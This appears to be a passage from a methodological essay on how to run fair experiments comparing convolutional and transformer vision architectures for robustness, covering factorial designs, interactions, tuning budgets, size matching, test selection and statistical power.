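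Comparing architectures under several training conditions can show whether one usually helps, whatever the pre-training. A single condition can mislead, since Liu and colleagues found that even for one architecture, neither CLIP nor DINO v2 was more stable under every perturbation. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) applies this approach to driving. It trains fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks on the same data with the same schedule, then repeats the comparison under two other sets of training conditions.

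Averaging comes closest to what people mean by intrinsic robustness, provided the separate values of $\tau(d,r)$ appear next to the average. Training from scratch can be one of the conditions, though in at least one case it made little difference. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) re-examined a large reported advantage of CNNs in classifying cells and found no clear advantage with either random or pre-trained starting weights.

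### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment trains every combination of the factors under study. One for intrinsic robustness could use these:

- Architecture (8 versions). MetaFormer is a transformer-like template that accepts different operations for moving information between patches. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Backbone-Optimizer Coupling Bias in Visual Representation Learning*, used four versions that differ only in this operation: none, pooling, convolution or attention. Each could have either a patch stem or a stem of small convolutions.
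- Pre-training (4 conditions). These could be none, photographs only, photographs with some drawings, and a random sample of web images. The three collections should be equally large, and networks without pre-training should get the same total number of training steps.
- Recipe (3 conditions). Two recipes are the same for every architecture, one simple and one modern. The third is tuned for each architecture separately.
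- Seeds (5 per combination). Each repeat has to start with pre-training, because repeating only the fine-tuning would leave out the variation between pre-training runs.

The total is $8\times4\times3\times5 = 480$ training runs, where each run includes any pre-training.

Leaving out even one combination of architecture and pre-training data can leave a conclusion unsupported. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) tests how well a network's features encode the positions of fingers in photographs of hands, measured by $R^2$, the share of variance explained. With ImageNet training, a large ConvNeXt scored 0.405 and a large ViT 0.379, a difference of 0.026. Pre-training the ConvNeXt on the larger ImageNet set raised its score to 0.455, a gain of 0.050. The paper concludes that data matter more than architecture, but it has no ViT trained on the larger set for comparison. If such a ViT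 scored 0.429, the two effects would be additive, whereas a score of 0.48 would reverse the ranking of the architectures on the larger set.

Sharma (2026), in *Supervision, Not Architecture*, went further with the task of matching points between two photographs of the same scene. The best published transformer for this task differed from earlier CNNs in both its attention mechanism and its training signal, and Sharma varied the two separately. He also retrained the CNN baseline instead of using its published weights. The retrained CNN matched 30.4% of points to within a pixel, compared with 32.1% for the published CNN and 28.2% for the basic transformer. With the published weights, the transformer's deficit would have been 3.9 percentage points instead of 2.2.

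For two versions of the transformer, all four combinations exist. The basic version averages features over fixed regions before computing attention. The other adds "deformable" attention, which learns the positions it samples. With artificially warped training pairs, the basic version scored 0.282 and the deformable one 0.203. With real pairs aligned by measured depth, they scored 0.283 and 0.237. The architecture effects and their interaction are therefore

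$$0.203-0.282=-0.079, \qquad 0.237-0.283=-0.046, \qquad I=-0.046-(-0.079)=0.033.$$

Deformable attention lowered the score under both training signals, but there is only weak evidence that the training signal changes this effect. Each figure comes from a single run, and two runs of one configuration differed by 0.017. The interaction is 0.033, and it combines the random variation of four runs.

The comparison with the CNN is less complete because Sharma never trained the CNN on the depth-aligned pairs. He reports that the new training signal closed about 40% of the transformer's deficit in estimating camera position, but the CNN might also have improved with that signal. He also lists two mismatches: the depth-aligned runs had about 1.5 times as many training steps, and only the transformers used an extra loss term.

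### Main effects and interactions

The accuracies under noise in this table are invented. The experiment has two architectures that differ only in whether they use convolution or attention, two pre-training sets and two recipes. Each figure is a percentage averaged over seeds.

| Pre-training and recipe (invented data) | Convolution | Attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, light augmentation | 50 | 45 | −5 |
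| Photographs, heavy augmentation | 56 | 55 | −1 |
| Web images, light augmentation | 56 | 58 | +2 |
| Web images, heavy augmentation | 60 | 68 | +8 |

The main effect of a factor is the average change it makes over all settings of the others. For architecture, it is the mean of the last column:

$$\frac{-5-1+2+8}{4} = +1.0.$$

The four web results average 60.5 and the four photograph results 51.5, so the main effect of the data is 9.0 points. The same calculation gives 7.5 points for the recipe.

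To find the interaction between architecture and data, one averages the architecture differences separately for each dataset and subtracts:

$$\frac{2+8}{2}-\frac{-5-1}{2} = 5-(-3) = 8.$$

The interaction between architecture and recipe is $\frac{-1+8}{2}-\frac{-5+2}{2}=5$. There is also a three-way interaction, because heavy augmentation increases the advantage of attention by 6 points with web images and by 4 with photographs, a difference of 2.

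Reporting only the main effect of +1.0 would suggest that architecture barely matters, although its effect is +5 points with web pre-training and −3 points in the other condition. The main effect also depends on which conditions the experimenter includes and how they are weighted. If web pre-training had three-quarters of the weight, the main effect would be $0.75\times5+0.25\times(-3)=3.0$.

Interactions can also depend on the scale used to measure accuracy. Suppose augmentation raises one network's accuracy from 50% to 60%, which multiplies its odds of a correct answer by 1.5. Multiplying another network's odds by 1.5 raises its accuracy from 90% to 93.1%. The two gains differ by 6.9 percentage points, so there is an interaction on that scale but none in odds. When accuracies are near 0% or 100%, it is worth checking whether an interaction appears on both scales.

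### One recipe for all, or the best recipe for each?

Pinto and colleagues objected that a shared training recipe had put DeiT at a disadvantage in Bai and colleagues' experiments. But if each family is trained with its own best recipe, a difference in robustness may again come from the recipe rather than the architecture.

Recent work on optimizers supports the objection. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *OmniOpt*, trained three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with over 20 optimizers. Each network did best with a different one. These are some of their clean accuracies, in per cent:

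| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | ResNet-50's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBelief | 80.53 | 70.66 | +9.87 |
| AdamW | 75.56 | 72.15 | +3.41 |
| Lion | 75.28 | 74.57 | +0.71 |
| Muon | 75.25 | 77.38 | −2.13 |

The CNN has a large advantage when both networks are trained with AdaBelief, but the transformer has a small one when both are trained with Muon. With the best optimizer for each, the ResNet leads by 3.15 points. The study took its settings from the 2024 work on MetaFormer and other networks, which gave ResNet-50 basic augmentation and DeiT-S a heavier recipe, so the lead with any one optimizer may not be due to architecture alone. The 12-point swing between AdaBelief and Muon is still good evidence that using the same optimizer for both networks can favor one of them. These results are for clean accuracy, and nobody seems to have published the same grid for robustness.

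Tuning every architecture with the same budget helps, but the budget can be measured in computing time or in number of trials. Equalizing computing time, as in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, gives slower networks fewer trials, while equalizing the number of trials gives them more computing time. The same number of trials also searches each setting less finely when a method has more settings. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) gave each of four optimizers 100 trials, although they had between three and seven settings to tune. On a regular grid, 100 trials cover about $100^{1/3}\approx4.6$ values of each of three settings, but only $100^{1/7}\approx1.9$ values of each of seven.

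A very small tuning budget also favours whichever method is less sensitive to its settings. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 configurations each of AdamW and Muon on small language models and ViTs. They then calculated how far short of the best configuration a researcher would fall by trying only a few at random. The expected shortfall was 7.52% for AdamW and 13.66% for Muon with one trial, and 0.09% and 0.67% with ten. Similarly, an architecture that trains well with almost any settings could look better in a study with few trials than in a thorough one.

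A tuning search can also find good scores before it gives a reliable ranking. In reinforcement learning, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that searches on continuous-control tasks often reached strong configurations while the ranking of the algorithms still depended on the tuning budget. A fair comparison should therefore report how each architecture's results change with the tuning budget. If the gap between architectures is still changing at the largest budget tested, that budget is too small for a reliable comparison.

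Tuning also needs a criterion for choosing the best recipe. Bai and colleagues chose their ResNet recipe by its results on the robustness tests. Li, Kumar and Pathak chose settings by accuracy on ordinary validation images, because in practice the shift isn't known in advance. Validation accuracy is the better criterion for measuring intrinsic robustness. The candidate recipes should also exclude augmentations that resemble the test perturbations, such as CutMix when the test is a patch attack. Otherwise the search may pick the recipe that best defends an architecture against the test instead of its best general recipe.

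The proposed experiment uses a fixed recipe to measure the effect of changing only the architecture, and a tuned recipe to measure the effect once everything that depends on the architecture has adapted to it. If attention improves robustness in all three recipe conditions, the dispute over fairness doesn't affect the conclusion. If it helps only after tuning, the benefit comes from the combination of attention and recipe.

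Training loss is another check on whether a recipe has handicapped a network. On the depth-aligned pairs, Sharma's deformable transformer ended with a training loss 14% lower than the basic version's but did worse on every test measure, in some cases only slightly. Poor optimization would normally raise the training loss, so it probably doesn't explain the worse test results. The check can't rule out every handicap, because too little regularization also gives a low training loss and poor test results.

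### Matching size, computation and clean accuracy

The number of weights is easy to match but is a poor measure of what a network can do. In their supplement, Pinto and colleagues note that the largest BiT ResNet has about four times as many weights as the next smaller version of the same depth, but the gains are often marginal. They also tried two theoretical measures of complexity instead, but neither worked for comparing different model families. One gave values between 72 and 298 for the BiT ResNets, but absolute values of about 1 or less for the ConvNeXts, ViTs and Swins trained on the same data.

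Matching computation is usually more informative but harder to define, because two networks with the same number of operations can take different amounts of time on the same hardware. The choice of what to match can even reverse a ranking. When Akhtar and colleagues trained language models on equal amounts of data, the optimizer Muon learned faster than AdamW, but AdamW did better with equal training time because Muon's updates took longer to compute.

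It may also be impossible to change one component while keeping everything else equal. Song and colleagues compared networks with almost the same number of weights, but their version with 64 intermediary vectors needed 28.0 billion operations per image, while another design, Perceiver IO, needed 23.4 billion. Widening Perceiver IO would equalize the computation, but the networks would then differ in width and number of weights.

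Matching clean accuracy has another problem, because the architecture affects clean accuracy. Suppose attention makes a network better at recognizing objects in general, and this also helps under noise. Enlarging the CNN until its clean accuracy is equal then removes part of attention's benefit from the comparison. The remaining difference is closer to effective robustness than to the whole effect of the architecture.

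The best solution is probably to train each architecture in at least three sizes and plot robustness against number of weights, computation and clean accuracy. Readers can then compare architectures at equal values of whichever measure they choose. In Bai and colleagues' longer runs, DeiT-S's lead depended heavily on whether the models were matched on size or on clean accuracy. Full curves would have shown both comparisons. Three sizes would triple the experiment to 1,440 runs, so a smaller study might vary size only for the convolution and attention versions.

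### Choosing the tests

Measuring intrinsic robustness requires test images unlike those any of the networks trained on. This is hard to guarantee with web data but easy to arrange when the experimenter assembles the training sets. In the proposed experiment, drawings would be a fair test for networks pre-trained only on photographs, but for networks pre-trained on web images, the results would partly reflect exposure to drawings during pre-training.

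All networks should receive the same images at the same resolution. In tests by Pinto and colleagues, changing only the preprocessing raised the largest BiT ResNet's accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 78.16% to 84.49%. They used one standard procedure for their main results, partly because choosing a separate one for each model on the test images would overfit to those images. If an architecture needs its own resolution, the experimenter can choose it on validation images and also report the results at the common resolution. The experimenter should add the perturbation to the original image, before any resizing or normalization, so that $\epsilon$ means the same for every network.

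The tests should cover noise, blur, digital distortion, natural shifts and attacks whose size is measured in more than one way, because an architecture can improve robustness to one and reduce it to another. Perturbations can also interact. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* changes one, two or three conditions of a driving scene at a time, such as night, snow or rain, and checks whether a combination does more harm than the separate effects would predict. An image benchmark could test noise and blur in the same way.

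Networks without adversarial training all score about zero at an attack size of $4/255$, so the experiment should measure accuracy at a series of much smaller sizes, for example from $0.05/255$ to $1/255$. The whole curve of accuracy against attack size is more useful than any one point, since the curves of two networks can cross.

Each architecture also needs attacks adapted to it, because gradient masking can make a fragile network look robust, and a shared attack may suit one network better than another. A tester can add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, include an attack that doesn't use gradients, and count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

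Results should appear both as raw accuracy and after adjustment for clean accuracy. The adjustment needs a trend line fitted to many networks across all the architectures. If the line were fitted only to CNNs, any difference in the transformers' trend would show up as extra robustness or a lack of it.

Finally, researchers should settle all these choices before they see the test results. Akhtar and colleagues froze their trained networks, selection rules and analysis before opening the test sets, then evaluated each selected network once.

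### How large a gap has to be

Singh and colleagues tested their networks on 5,000 images. If a network's true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its score on $n$ random images is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.48\times0.52}{5000}} \approx 0.0071,$$

or 0.7 points for a score near 48%. If two networks made their mistakes independently, the standard error of the gap between them would be $\sqrt2$ times as large, or 1.0 point. ConvNeXt-T's final lead of 1.4 points over ViT-S would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to +3.4, which includes zero.

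But both networks saw the same images, and networks tend to fail on the same difficult ones. A paired analysis takes advantage of this. Let $b$ be the share of images that only the first network classifies correctly and $c$ the share that only the second does. The gap is $b-c$, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose that, of the 5,000 images, only the first network is right on 535 and only the second is right on 465. Then $b=0.107$, $c=0.093$ and the standard error is 0.63 points. The gap of 1.4 points is now 2.2 standard errors, which excludes zero at the usual 95% level. If the networks disagreed on 500 images instead of 1,000, the same gap would be 3.1 standard errors. This calculation requires the result for each image, so authors should publish those results as well as the averages.

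Even a precise paired result compares only two particular sets of weights. Retraining either architecture might change the gap, and adding test images doesn't measure this variation. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as corruption error did for one of Wang and colleagues' networks. With one run per architecture, seed variation adds a standard error of $0.6\sqrt2\approx0.85$ points to the gap. Combined with the paired error of 0.63, the total is about 1.06 points, so the 1.4-point lead is again weak evidence. With five runs per architecture, the contribution from seeds falls to 0.38 points.

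The number of runs should depend on the smallest effect of interest. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ a true difference that the experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level. Ignoring the error from the test images, each architecture needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. For $\sigma=0.6$ and $\delta=1$ point, that is 6. Detecting an interaction of 1 point between two architectures and two datasets takes about 12 runs for each of the four combinations, because the random variation of all four adds up. This favours the factorial design, in which the main effect of architecture draws on the runs from every condition.

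Matched seeds can reduce the noise a little. Different architectures can't start from the same weights, but they can train on the same images in the same order with the same random crops. The analysis should then compare the runs in pairs. It should also count each training run, rather than each test image, as a repeat. Akhtar and colleagues did this with five matched seeds.

Running more seeds doesn't replace tuning, however. Five repeats of a badly tuned network can give a precise estimate of its performance, but they don't show how it would perform if tuned well. In the reinforcement learning runs, the choice of settings caused more variation than the choice of seed in 92% of cases.

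Another common mistake is to count every test result as independent evidence. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) tested a diagnostic on six CLIP models and eight datasets, for 48 results in total. On one dataset, the diagnostic failed for all six models. The paper puts the effective sample size nearer to 8 than to 48. Similarly, an architecture's wins on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions aren't 15 independent results, because several of the corruptions are kinds of noise or blur.

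### Cost, and whether small experiments predict large ones

Tuning adds to the compute needed for the 480 runs of the proposed experiment, but short trials can limit the increase. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) tried 50 to 100 configurations per optimizer at 20% of the full training length, then retrained the best ones at full length with three seeds. The whole study took about 1,400 GPU-hours. With 50 short trials for each of the 32 combinations of architecture and pre-training, tuning would add the equivalent of $32\times50\times0.2=320$ full runs to the proposed experiment, for a total of 800.

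Short trials also introduce bias, because some networks benefit more from long training than others. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, ViT-S gained more from it than ConvNeXt-T. Settings that look best after a fifth of the training may therefore suit one family better than the other.

A much smaller version could compare convolution with attention using two pre-training sets, two fixed recipes and five seeds, which takes 40 runs. Training only half of the eight combinations would save more runs, but this works only if the interactions are small. In the invented table, suppose the experimenter had trained attention only with photographs and light augmentation (45) or web images and heavy augmentation (68), and convolution only with photographs and heavy augmentation (56) or web images and light augmentation (56). The estimated effect of the data would be $\frac{68+56}{2}-\frac{45+56}{2}=11.5$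 points, compared with 9.0 in the full experiment. The extra 2.5 points come from the interaction between architecture and recipe.

Most groups have enough compute to run the full design only on small networks, and the results may not hold for large ones. When *OmniOpt* trained language models of four sizes, the optimizer Muon did best at 60 and 130 million weights, but APOLLO did best at 350 million and 1 billion. Differences between architectures can also shrink with more pre-training or larger networks. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) measured how closely networks' features match activity in the brain's visual system. With little pre-training, the families differed clearly and ViTs lagged behind a recurrent CNN. With much more, many architectures reached similar levels, and ViTs could overtake that CNN. Similarity to the brain is a different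 property from robustness, but Singh and colleagues saw a comparable change under attack, where the large benefit of a convolutional stem mostly disappeared in bigger networks.

Versions of the same training that use less compute can fail in a similar way. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* found that training only the output layer predicted the results of full fine-tuning better than a short run of full fine-tuning did. Training only the output layer is useful for discarding poor candidates, but the candidate it ranked first was not the best after full fine-tuning.

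A small factorial experiment is most useful for finding which interactions are large. Researchers can then train a few of the architectures at two or three larger sizes, keeping the pre-training conditions that changed the architectures' ranking. If the gap between convolution and attention narrows steadily with size, extrapolating from the small experiment would overstate the gap at larger sizes.
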